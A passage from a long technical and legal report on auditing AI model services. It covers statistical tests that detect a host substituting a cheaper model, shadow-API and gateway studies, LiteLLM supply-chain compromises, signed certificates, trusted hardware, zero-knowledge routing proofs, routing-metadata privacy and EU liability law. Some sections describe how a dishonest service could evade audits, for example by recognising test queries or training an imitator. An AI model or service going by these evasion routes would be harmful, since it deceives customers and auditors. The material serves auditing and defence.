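| Share of requests replaced (e) | Telltales expected per 100 queries | Queries needed | Queries needed if model B never produces a telltale |
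|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15.7 | 21 | 12 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 100 | 37 |
| 5% | 3.45 | 315 | 75 |
| 1% | 1.49 | about 4,500 | 379 |

When e falls from 10% to 1%, the number of queries needed grows about tenfold without background telltales (last column) and 45-fold with them (third column). The number is proportional to 1/e without background telltales, but with them its growth approaches 1/e² once the extra telltales are few compared with the background ones. An auditor can rarely rely on the 1/e rate, because it takes many samples to establish that a response is rare. Zhang, Zhang and Qin calculate that keeping false alarms below 5% in an audit of 50 queries, where any telltale raises the alarm, takes about 3,000 strings from the advertised model, even if none of them is a telltale.

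### How well IRIS detects dilution

Zhang, Zhang and Qin created diluted services by mixing real responses from the 17 models, which they accessed through OpenRouter. With 80 queries and 30% of responses replaced, IRIS detected the dilution 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms. Detection fell to 67% when 20% of responses were replaced, 30% when 10% were, and 11% when 5% were. The estimates of e were typically off by about 0.04. When the researchers removed the replacement model from the set of known models, detection at 30% replacement fell only to 78%, so an auditor doesn't have to guess the replacement model in advance.

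The 85% covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs that passed a preliminary check that their telltale rates differed enough. Many of the other 54 involved close relatives, such as two Qwen models, or an advertised model whose strings were not distinctive. In one test, GPT-4o-mini replaced 30% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's responses and IRIS never detected it. Most pairs had no false alarms, but one had a false-alarm rate of 56%. A stricter version of the test reduced the average false-alarm rate to 0.65% and the highest to 39%, but it also lowered detection to 78%. The insurer should therefore ask for the error rates for its own model and the most likely cheap replacements, since the averages may not apply to them.

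### Other tests that use only text

An older method, introduced in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), compares a service with a trusted copy of the model. The auditor sends both the same prompts, such as the openings of 25 Wikipedia articles, and collects about ten continuations of each prompt from each source. A program then counts how often two texts have the same character in the same position. If texts from the same source match each other more often than texts from different sources do, the two sources probably produce different distributions of text. To estimate how large a difference could arise by chance, the program repeatedly shuffles the texts between the two groups and recalculates the difference.

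This method can detect any kind of change in the distribution, including reduced numerical precision, further training and watermarks (statistical patterns that identify a text as AI-generated). It had a median detection rate of 77.4% against reduced precision and watermarks. However, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it detected reduced precision in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5%. An auditor should therefore test the method on a known substitution before trusting a result that shows no change. The method also doesn't identify the replacement model or estimate e.

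The October 2026 relay test by Miao and colleagues does both. Its five prompts, which are even simpler than those of IRIS, ask the model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. The auditor sends each prompt 50 times and compares the counts with 1,000 stored responses from a trusted source. A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each prompt, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the service runs the model it claims to. To combine the p-values, the auditor averages tan[π(1/2 − p)] over the five prompts. A p-value of 0.5 contributes 0 and one of 0.001 contributes 318, so one prompt with a very low p-value can determine the result. If one prompt has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005.

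Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models. For the four advertised models they examined in detail, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. In simulations of dilution where the replacement handled half of the requests, the typical error in its estimated share was about 6 percentage points, which fell to 3 points with four times as many requests. If a host tells the insurer that it falls back on a particular smaller model only when overloaded, the auditor can also use the method to estimate how often that model answers.

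| Test | What the auditor requests | What the result includes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Continuations of ordinary text | Whether the distributions differ | Neither names the replacement nor estimates e |
| IRIS | Random strings | A flag, an estimate of e and the likely replacement | Small shares and closely related models |
| Relay test | Choices from short lists | A p-value, an estimate of e and the likely replacement | Flags changes of settings as well as of model |

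In Zhang, Zhang and Qin's comparison on six Qwen models, IRIS and model equality testing both detected full substitution almost perfectly once they had eight responses, so the insurer could use whichever is cheaper for that purpose. If it suspects dilution, it needs a method calibrated for small shares.

### Differences that are not fraud

A flag means that the responses differ from the reference, which can happen for innocent reasons such as a difference in numerical precision. A model's weights are numbers, and a host can store each one in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes the model cheaper to run but changes some of its responses.

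Zhang, Zhang and Qin used IRIS to compare hosts that offered the same three open-weight models through OpenRouter, and found detectable differences in 14 of 15 pairs of hosts. For DeepSeek's model, a host that advertised 4-bit precision was easy to tell from one that advertised 8-bit. IRIS also distinguished perfectly between two hosts of Mistral Nemo that both advertised 8-bit precision. The researchers attribute this to differences in the software that runs the model. The only pair they could not tell apart was two hosts of 16-bit Llama. The comparison had no trusted reference, so it cannot show which hosts, if any, were serving a model incorrectly.

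Hidden instructions and settings can also make an audit flag a service whose model hasn't changed. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but changed its settings or added instructions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, such as a neutral system message or a shorter output limit. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case. IRIS is less sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. It flagged 8% of services after a small change in temperature, but 61% after a change in reasoning effort. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that system prompts added by hosts make text-based tests flag honest services. It therefore tests which tools the model chooses to call, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested.

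*API-TAIL* (2026) also addresses dilution, by looking for individual responses that would be unusual for the advertised model at any temperature. Replacing some of the model's responses introduces such outliers, whereas changing a setting shifts all the responses together. The method kept false alarms to 6.9% or less on 26 honest services. When 10% of responses were replaced, it detected the replacement at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions.

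If a test flags the insurer's host, the auditor can repeat it on the vendor's own service the same day to check whether the vendor has updated the model. The auditor can then check which precision and settings the host promised, and compare the two services' verdicts on several hundred closed claims. A host that promised 16-bit precision but delivered 4-bit has broken its promise even if no verdict changes. If the host promised nothing about precision, it may have done nothing wrong, but the insurer should still switch hosts if the verdicts get worse. The case for fraud is stronger when the responses match a specific cheaper model, although a configuration mistake could also cause that.

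### How common misrepresentation is

The highest published figures come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting its source, often in countries where the vendors do not sell. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular services between September and December 2025, and 11 of the 24 combinations failed an identity check. At two services, responses sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

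Chance is unlikely to explain 11 failures. In a trial with known models, the identity check wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 would be expected to fail by mistake. However, four of the 11 failures don't look like cost-cutting, because the responses matched a larger or newer model from the same vendor, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The service may have mislabelled its models, or the check may have confused closely related ones.

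Passing the check did not guarantee quality either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the services may have switched off or reduced the model's reasoning. An insurer that checked only which model answered would have missed this, so it should also test accuracy on its own claims.

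Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, examined ten commercial gateways with a tool called GateScope. The tool sends 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography, and a classifier uses the structure and correctness of each answer to predict whether the claimed model wrote it. For GPT-5, the classifier recognised 97% of answers from OpenAI and between 13% and 97% of those from the gateways. If the classifier never mistook another model for GPT-5, the lowest figure would correspond to another model answering about 87% of requests. But hidden instructions or shortened prompts could also make genuine answers unrecognisable, and Lin and colleagues note that they could not see inside the gateways. They also compared bills for GPT-4o with published prices. Eight gateways charged the correct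 amount, one overcharged by 7.6% and another by 62.8%.

Even established hosts can deviate from the published model. In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 combinations of host and Llama model and found 11 whose responses differed from those of Meta's released weights. Differences in numerical precision may explain some of these results.

The largest survey, *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), tested 428 routers for attacks, so it gives no rate of misrepresentation. Of these routers, 400 were free services from public communities and 28 were bought from online shops. Nine inserted malicious code into responses, and 17 accessed cloud credentials the researchers had planted as bait. These results are a good reason not to send claim files through an unknown router, whichever model answers.

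None of these studies estimates how often a documented gateway under contract to an insurer misrepresents its models. The shadow-API study excluded OpenRouter and the large cloud platforms, and the GateScope study did not name its gateways. Without that rate, an auditor can't tell how likely a flagged service is to be dishonest. Suppose 5% of 1,000 services dilute, and a test detects 85% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag about 42 dishonest services and 19 honest ones, so nearly a third of the flagged services will be honest. A second test with new queries would remove most false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by a host's hidden instructions, which would affect both tests in the same way.

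### What tests from outside can miss

A service can send test queries to the advertised model and ordinary requests to the cheaper one. A request for sixteen random bits is easy to recognise. Zhang, Zhang and Qin trained a simple text filter that caught three of four reworded versions. Hiding the bits in a line that looked like a device log defeated a filter that examined only the output, and IRIS could still identify the model. They also suggest asking for a few random digits at the start of an ordinary task. The insurer could collect responses to a request for a random reference code from a trusted source, then make the same request before each claim assessment. A service whose operator worked out the code's purpose could still evade the test. A provider can also train a cheaper model to imitate the advertised model's response patterns.

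A host may switch models only in the evening, when demand is high, so a morning audit would miss the switch. In one simulation, when replaced requests came in blocks of about 16 instead of at random, detection fell from 100% to 77%, and the usual confidence interval for e contained the true value only 35% of the time. The auditor should spread the queries over several days and treat each period as one block when calculating the margin of error.

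A clean result applies only to the queries in the audit. It cannot show which model refused a particular water-damage claim last March, because the host might have changed its practice since then. The insurer would need evidence that the host created when it answered that claim, such as a signature.

All these tests also require a claim about which model should answer. Fugu does not disclose which models worked on a request, so there is no advertised P to compare with and no meaningful e. Sending random strings to such a controller would at most reveal which worker it chooses for random strings, and it might choose a different one for insurance claims. If the operator cooperates, the auditor can bypass the controller and test each host behind it separately. Otherwise, the auditor can check whether the answers are good and whether they change over time, but not which company's model wrote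 them.

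## Making routing records that can be checked

The controller's log is usually the only record of which model answered a past request. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, point out that gateways choose the models and also write the records used to explain and bill for those choices. A dishonest operator could call a cheaper model, hide a fallback or invent token counts, and still return a normal-looking response. The log can also be false if someone has broken into the gateway, even when the operator is honest.

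### Two attacks on LiteLLM

Companies use LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, to reach many vendors' models. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public site for Python packages. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, traces the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy, a compromised tool that LiteLLM depended on. The malware collected passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) says the packages were online for about 40 minutes. But a security company later linked an archive of the stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

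LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean version six days later, from a new release pipeline with stronger security checks. But LiteLLM (2026) reports that on October 21 its own pipeline "built, signed and published" another malicious version. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) explains that staff had accidentally published a master key in May, noticed the mistake and failed to revoke the key. The attacker used it to reach LiteLLM's code and obtain two engineers' access tokens, then started the release with one token and approved it with the other. About 49,000 downloads followed in less than two hours.

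The published accounts report stolen credentials but don't mention altered routing logs. But the October malware also loaded tools for running commands on infected machines, and an attacker with that access to a gateway could probably edit its log. According to LiteLLM's first account of the attack, parts of which it later corrected, the attacker deleted records of the release process, which left investigators with fewer logs. The malicious version also carried LiteLLM's signature, which proves which key signed the file but doesn't prove that the file is safe.

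### Ordinary and append-only logs

An ordinary log is a file or database table where the controller adds an entry for each request. It requires few resources, but anyone with write access can change it.

The easiest protection is to compare the log with a record that someone else keeps. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) surveyed the documentation of eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms. It reports that Amazon's CloudTrail service, by default, records the caller and the requested model for every standard call to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, and keeps these records for 90 days. If model B ran on Bedrock, an auditor could look for calls that appear only in the log or only in CloudTrail. This would reveal a hidden or invented call, but not a changed verdict, because CloudTrail doesn't record the text of the call.

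An append-only log makes later changes visible. It uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short string in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h(n) = H(h(n − 1), entry n)

If someone changes a vote in entry 500, the hash of that entry and of every later one changes. The operator could recalculate them all, so somebody else has to hold a copy of a recent hash. The insurer's controller could send its latest hash to the auditor every evening, and the auditor could then detect any later change to that day's entries. Large logs arrange their hashes in a tree, so checking whether one entry belongs to a log of a million takes about 20 hashes.

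Yao and colleagues note that logs of this kind are already established for website certificates and software. An auditor can use them to confirm that nobody altered an entry after the auditor received the hash. But if the controller calls a cheap model and records it as "model B", the false record will pass every later check of the log.

### Signatures from the company that ran the model

A serving certificate adds evidence that the controller can't create by itself. The host keeps a secret signing key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them. In Yao and colleagues' version, the signature covers the request's number, the model's name, the request the model received and a hash of the response. If B's host signed a recommendation to pay and the controller recorded a refusal, the hashes would not match. Signing takes the host 3.84 milliseconds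 on average, and checking takes 2.47. Each certificate takes up 0.145 kilobytes, so a million would take up about 150 megabytes.

Controllers often have good reasons to change a request, such as adding the insurer's instructions. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signature format that allows such changes. The customer can have the signature cover the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. In the last case, the signature also records which of those fields were absent, so a gateway cannot add one undetected. Trusted intermediaries sign a receipt for each change they make. If the customer marks the signature as required, a service that can't provide one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

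A host that runs a cheaper model can still sign its responses with the name of the expensive one. Guan says the signature does not prove which weights produced a response, whether the host added a hidden prompt, or whether the response is true. Tests based on outputs alone are therefore still useful for checking the host.

AEX is a prototype. Guan wrote in March 2026 that hosted models' interfaces offered little direct evidence that a response belonged to a given request. Yao and colleagues cite the signed origin labels on ChatGPT images as a related practice. The insurer would probably have to negotiate with its vendors to get signed text responses.

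### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that hides a program and its data from the computer's operator. The hardware can sign a hash of the running program, a process called remote attestation. A customer can compare this hash with that of an approved program before sending any data. Amazon sells such environments as Nitro Enclaves.

Wang and Tian protect a gateway by isolating one program from the rest of its software. Only this program can read requests, choose a route and contact the vendor, while the rest handles logins and quotas. The customer and the operator each supply rules, and the program uses only routes that both allow.

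These rules can cover fallbacks. For example, the insurer might allow a backup host for B only after B's main host times out. Going straight to the backup would then break the rules, even though the backup is on the list of approved hosts. When the response is complete, the program signs a record of every attempt, the vendor's token count, the expected charge and a hash of the response. If the operator withholds this record, the customer can't confirm the result but knows that something is missing.

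In a controlled test with one request at a time, the software added less than half a millisecond. A prototype on Nitro Enclaves completed 30 live requests, but each had only one route, so none tested a live fallback. The insurer would have to trust the hardware and the people who reviewed the program. Wang and Tian exclude physical attacks. A vendor could also still run the wrong model behind the correct address.

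Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. In Wang and Tian's design, the operator can announce a new version, but each customer keeps its own list of approved hashes. With such a list, a company could have blocked LiteLLM's October release until someone had reviewed it, while a company that accepted anything LiteLLM signed would have run the release.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and VeriRouter

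A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. It is useful when a company such as Sakana AI wants to keep its routing method secret. If the operator lets an auditor see the rule and the logged requests, the auditor can usually rerun the rule with much less computation than a proof requires.

VeriRouter, which Yao and colleagues published in October 2026, is designed to detect three violations by a dishonest controller:

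- It chooses an ineligible model, for instance by sending a medical question to a cheap general model while claiming to use a specialist one.
- It rewrites the request without approval, by removing one of the customer's instructions or adding sponsored content.
- It alters the response, or presents a cheap model's answer as an expensive model's.

Harmful rewriting can also be accidental. In July 2026, a LiteLLM update moved system messages to a different part of the requests that Claude Code, a coding program, sent through Bedrock. The answers remained correct, but the change stopped the vendor from reusing text it had already processed. Daily spending doubled or tripled for the customers who reported the problem.

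The private rule in VeriRouter is a collection of example requests, each labelled with a model. The controller converts a new request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the most similar examples, and may choose only from the models on their labels. If the five examples closest to a water-damage claim are labelled B, B, B, C and C, the controller may use B or C but not A.

Before the service starts, the operator commits to this collection by hashing it together with a secret random number and publishing the result. The hash hides the examples, but the operator can't replace them later without being caught. The operator also commits to all the text that the controller may add to requests. An independent auditor reads the private material, checks it against the commitments, and signs the commitments. Each vendor publishes a public key for verifying the responses it signs.

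The procedure for a single claim is as follows.

1. The customer sends the request with a new identifying number.
2. The controller selects a model and proves the selection. The proof shows that it calculated the similarity scores from the committed examples, followed the search procedure and found the chosen model among the results.
3. The controller prepares the final request and proves the rewriting. The proof shows that the customer's messages are all present, unchanged and in order, and that every addition comes from the committed text and is in a permitted position.
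4. The vendor runs the model and signs a serving certificate. The certificate and the rewriting proof contain the same commitment to the final request, so the controller can't prove one request and send another.
5. The customer's software checks the two proofs and the certificate, which takes about 12 milliseconds.

On a cloud machine with 32 virtual processors, the selection proof took 21.92 seconds on average and the rewriting proof 4.24 seconds. The fastest general-purpose tools that finished the same jobs took 477 minutes for selection and 7.1 minutes for rewriting. Two other approaches to the selection proof ran out of memory at 256 gigabytes.

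Part of the improvement comes from how VeriRouter proves the search. The search keeps a queue of candidates and repeatedly removes the best one. A general-purpose tool replays every state of the queue, while VeriRouter examines only the sequence of additions and removals. It checks that each added item is either removed once or remains at the end, that each removed item was the best one present, and that the remaining items are in order. Yao and colleagues prove that these checks are enough. For a sequence of 100,000 operations, the proof took 66 seconds instead of 57 minutes.

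Customers wait much less than the full proving time because the controller works on the proofs while the model writes its answer. In test conversations, a turn took 28.68 seconds without verification. VeriRouter added 4.08 seconds when it selected a model for every turn, and 0.11 seconds when it fixed the model for the whole conversation. With a faster model, more of the proving would remain after the answer was finished. If a model assessed a windscreen claim in five seconds, an average selection proof would need at least another 17 seconds. The insurer could accept that delay, since it doesn't have to write to the policyholder immediately, but 10,000 selection proofs made one after another would occupy such a machine for about 61 hours.

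The guarantee also requires vendors to be honest and not to collude with the controller. That assumption is doubtful when one company is both vendor and controller, as Google is when its gateway chooses Gemini. Yao and colleagues say such cases need independent evidence, such as trusted hardware or a proof of the model's own computation. Independent hosts may not be honest either, as the tests of shadow APIs suggest.

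| Evidence | What it can prove | Whom the insurer must trust | Cost | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | What the operator recorded | The operator and anyone who can edit the log | Storage | Common in gateways |
| Append-only log | Nobody changed an entry after a certain time | The operator, when it writes the entry | Hashing and an outside copy of recent hashes | Established for website certificates and software |
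| Serving certificate | The holder of a key signed this response to this request | The host | About 4 milliseconds per response | Research prototypes for text |
| Trusted hardware | An approved program handled the request | The hardware maker and the program's reviewers | Under half a millisecond in a software test | Hardware on sale, gateway still a prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The controller followed a committed rule | The auditor who approved the rule | About 26 seconds of computing for selection and rewriting | Research prototype |

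### What a valid proof leaves open

VeriRouter leaves it to the auditor to judge the quality of the rule before approving it, and a good review would include the routing tests described earlier. The auditor must also approve a new commitment whenever the operator changes the examples. Yao and colleagues suggest publishing the approvals in an append-only log so customers can see the full history.

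VeriRouter searches rounded numbers, so the operator may have to change its rule to use the system. The sets of eligible models from the rounded search overlapped with those from an unrounded search by 92% to 96% on average. This is a small change, but the insurer should test the rounded rule, since that is the one it would use on its claims.

Even a good rule leaves the controller some freedom. The selection proof shows only that the chosen model was eligible, so if B and C both qualify, the controller can always pick the cheaper one. It could also send B the same question several times and choose which answer to return, since each would have a valid signature. Vendors could prevent this by refusing to sign two responses for the same request number. If B misreads the exclusion clause, the proofs will show only that an eligible model received an approved request and that the customer received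 B's answer unaltered.

VeriRouter covers one request to one model, but in the insurer's service a reviewing model reads what A, B and C have just written. The operator cannot commit to those verdicts in advance, so they would not count as approved additions under the rewriting proof. Yao and colleagues propose combining VeriRouter with proofs of the models' own computation when a model generates the added text. AEX's signed receipts can link a final answer to an earlier output. But a receipt doesn't prove that the change was reasonable, and the customer may not see every output in between.

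The insurer could make its vote checkable without a zero-knowledge proof by keeping the signed responses from A, B and C and the signed request to the reviewing model. An auditor could then recount the votes and check whether the reviewer received the plumber's report. In a longer workflow, such as one of Fugu-Ultra's, each step could list the hashes of the earlier outputs it used, so that an auditor could trace the final answer back to the original file. The auditor could not tell from the signatures whether the controller had also called a fourth model and discarded its answer, and would still need to compare the number of calls with the vendors' records.

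### What the choice of model reveals about people

The record an auditor needs can reveal private information even if it contains none of the text. Chen found that at least six of the eleven surveyed systems can record each request's model and time and link them to the caller without keeping the content. OpenRouter and LiteLLM do this by default. Every member of an OpenRouter organisation can see which models the other members used, when, and at what cost.

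The model's name reveals something about the content because the router chooses the model based on that content. If the insurer sent all injury claims to a medical model, anyone who saw that model's name beside a claim number would know the claim involved an injury.

Chen tested whether less obvious routing also reveals topics, using about 1.7 million real requests from two public collections. For the main test, Chen set RouteLLM to send half of the non-sensitive requests to the stronger of its two models. Because logs often include token counts too, Chen compared sensitive requests with others of similar length. RouteLLM sent requests involving harassment or self-harm to the strong model 19 percentage points less often than comparable requests. It sent medical requests there 31 points less often and sexual requests 10 points more often. A second router, notdiamond-0001, favoured the weak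 model in all four categories, though its self-harm result on new prompts could have been due to chance.

The medical figures are the least certain. A language model labelled these requests, and only about 70% of its medical labels matched a reference set that another AI system had produced. Chen had required 85% agreement and therefore treats all the medical results as exploratory.

An observer can learn little about a request from one routing decision. In one of the collections, about 3.3% of requests were labelled medical. RouteLLM sent 19% of these to the strong model, compared with 50% of the non-sensitive requests. Knowing that a request went to the weak model would therefore raise the chance that it was medical only from about 3.3% to about 5%.

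A series of routing decisions reveals more about a user than a single decision does. Chen tried to distinguish users who often asked medical questions from users who never did, based on each person's first 20 routing decisions. Given one user of each kind, the method would rank them correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was below the 75% target Chen had set in advance. For a router that classifies requests by subject, the figure was 92%, though Chen regards this as an upper estimate. To reach 71%, the method needed only the number of requests sent to the strong model, which a bill can reveal. In a related comparison, access to the itemised log added only about two points, so hiding the log while still issuing a bill for each person would do little to protect privacy.

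### Keeping the record useful and private

Chen's most successful defence changes the routing so that each sensitive category goes to the strong model as often as other requests of similar length. With accurate category labels, this removed almost all of the medical difference. In a separate benchmark, it changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and slightly reduced costs. But with a lightweight classifier, it removed only about half of the medical difference. Treating all sensitive topics as one group also failed, because RouteLLM sent some topics to the strong model more often and others to the weak one. Even with accurate labels, the test on users' first 20 decisions still ranked 60% of pairs correctly.

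Keeping the same model for a whole conversation greatly reduces VeriRouter's delay, but it reduced this figure only from 72% to 69%. Another defence sends exactly half of each person's requests to the strong model. For every two requests, the first follows the router's choice and the second goes to the other model. The total then reveals nothing after an even number of requests, but anyone with the ordered log can ignore every second entry. Chen did this and still ranked 73% of pairs correctly after 20 requests.

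These defences also make auditing harder. To judge the router, an auditor needs its original choice and the reason for overriding it. But if the log contains the original choice, anyone who reads it can bypass the defence, and a stored label such as "medical" would reveal the topic directly. The insurer could give most staff a record of the model that was used and keep the original choice in a separate, sealed record.

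Zero-knowledge proofs do not remove this conflict. VeriRouter hides the operator's examples from customers, but the controller still reads the request, and the model's name remains visible.

The insurer could still protect the sealed record against alteration by encrypting the full trace and putting only a commitment to it in the append-only log. A plain hash of the model's name would reveal the name, because anyone could hash "A", "B" and "C" and see which result matched. Wang and Tian also note that a hash fixes a value without keeping it secret. Each commitment therefore needs its own secret random number, which the insurer would store with the trace and disclose to the auditor when necessary.

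This arrangement also lets the insurer delete the trace and its random number once policyholders can no longer challenge a decision. The remaining commitment keeps the chain of hashes intact but no longer reveals anything about the claim. Chen recommends limiting how long operators keep routing metadata, but LiteLLM never deletes its spending logs by default. Old logs can contain more than the operator intended. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a bug that could write API keys, the passwords for model services, into spending logs and monitoring records. Deleting the insurer's records does not remove the copies that vendors and cloud platforms keep, so the insurer should leave policyholders' names out of its requests and ask for bills that cover the whole service instead of individual users.

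## Who is responsible and what auditors may inspect

A sealed trace helps only if someone has a duty to keep it and hand it over. When the insurer wrongly refuses the water-damage claim, the policyholder usually has a contract only with the insurer, which owes the payment whichever model misread the file. Legislation and the insurer's own contracts determine whether it can find out what went wrong and recover its costs from another company, such as a separate operator of the controller.

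| Party | What it can know | What it can change | Who can make it disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | How it trained the model, known weaknesses, planned updates | The model and its safeguards | Its direct customers under contract, regulators, courts |
| Host | The calls it served, and the version and settings it used | The version, precision and settings | Its direct customers under contract, regulators, courts |
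| Controller operator | The whole sequence, including rejected models and discarded answers | The pool, routing rule, prompts and vote | The insurer under contract, regulators, courts |
| Insurer | The claim file, the letter, the complaint and the correct outcome | Whether to pay, and when staff must decide | The policyholder, an ombudsman, regulators, courts |

The controller operator has the most evidence but no contract with the policyholder. The vendors may not know that their models decide insurance claims. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) writes that when a system coordinates several models, the company at the end of the chain may be unable to identify every supplier, and that a supplier may not know how others use its product.

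### Whether the EU's AI Act covers the claim

Most of the AI Act's duties on logs and suppliers apply only to "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe the relevant entry, point 5(c), as covering "risk assessment and pricing in the case of life and health insurance". On that wording, a service that decides water-damage claims under home insurance is not high-risk.

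It is less clear whether the high-risk category covers health insurance claims, because deciding whether to pay a claim is different from assessing a risk or setting a price. According to the law firm William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, the Commission's draft guidelines keep a life or health pricing system in the category even if it also helps to detect fraud, unless the fraud detection is really a separate system with its own purpose. A health insurer therefore probably couldn't take its pricing system out of the category by adding claims handling. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and opened it to consultation until 23 June (Lehtmets, 2026).

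The high-risk duties have also not started, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption is hard to apply to a controller whose pool of models changes every few weeks, because the regulation contains no test for whether replacing a model is a significant design change. An operator could argue that replacing a model with its successor leaves the design unchanged, while a regulator could reply that the new model decides cases differently.

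### Logs and suppliers under the AI Act

Suppose the insurer also sells health cover and uses the same controller to set premiums. That service would fall under the Act's high-risk rules from December 2027. Under the Act, the provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer uses it. Here the controller operator is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. If the insurer built the service itself, it would be both provider and deployer.

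The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires the provider to design the system to record events automatically. The European Union's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) requires the provider to keep those logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* text sets the same minimum for the deployer. Insurers and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about them.

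Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's own control. Schnurr points out that a company using a model through a vendor's interface typically cannot access the vendor's logs. The insurer might therefore comply fully while holding only final answers. Six months may also be too short. If a customer complained 14 months after a decision, both companies could lawfully have deleted the logs eight months earlier, unless another law required them to be kept longer.

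Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies a part of it to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will receive. The European Union's July amendment added AI models by name to the list of parts and allowed fines for breaches. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not, even if they publish the model openly.

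The article mentions only agreements between the provider and its suppliers, which could mean a separate agreement with every vendor in the pool. Schnurr considers this unworkable for long chains and recommends passing information along existing contracts. The vendors would inform the controller operator, which would inform the insurer. Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could avoid the duty by ruling out high-risk use in their terms, unless they knew of such use and accepted it.

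This is an interpretation, and Schnurr asks for official guidance on how far the duty extends up the chain. The think tank CERRE published the paper in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. The companies are not responsible for its contents, but its limits on suppliers' duties would benefit large suppliers. Passing information along a chain is practical, but the insurer then depends on the operator to ask the vendors the right questions.

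If the insurer itself turned a general-purpose controller into a pricing tool, the insurer would become the provider. Under the amended Article 25(2), the original operator would then have to supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give the insurer targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the operator has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, so a sentence in the terms of use could remove the insurer's right to test the controller.

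The EU AI Act covers providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Sakana AI does not offer Fugu in the EU or the wider European Economic Area while it works on complying with data-protection law and other EU rules.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Claimants can recover compensation only for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and for the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. An unpaid insurance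 claim is not covered, so the policyholder would have to rely on the insurance contract.

The directive could matter if the same service caused physical damage. Suppose the refusal letter also told the policyholder that the wiring was dry and safe to switch on, and the house then caught fire. A court would first have to decide that this advice made the software defective, meaning it did not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect. If so, the controller operator could be liable as the manufacturer. If the insurer had developed the service for its own use, it would count as the manufacturer.

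Model B's vendor could also be liable if B was a defective component that made the whole product defective. The directive's definition of a component includes digital services that a product needs in order to work, so it appears to cover a model the controller calls over the internet. If both companies are liable, the policyholder can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the policyholder. However, a manufacturer can give up its right to recover from a small software supplier, such as a routing startup, so it should check its contracts for such a clause.

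B's vendor has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the whole product or in the manufacturer's instructions. If the controller left the electrician's report out of B's prompt, the vendor could argue that any model would have given the same advice. The counterfactual replays described earlier could provide evidence by showing whether B gives safe advice when given the report.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. That defence fails if the defect came from a software update within the manufacturer's control, which includes updates by others that the manufacturer authorised or consented to. Whether an operator consents to a vendor's unannounced update by continuing to call the model is debatable.

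Two provisions help a claimant who cannot inspect how the system works. Once the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with measures to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present that evidence in an understandable form, which would matter if the only record of a routing decision were a list of scores.

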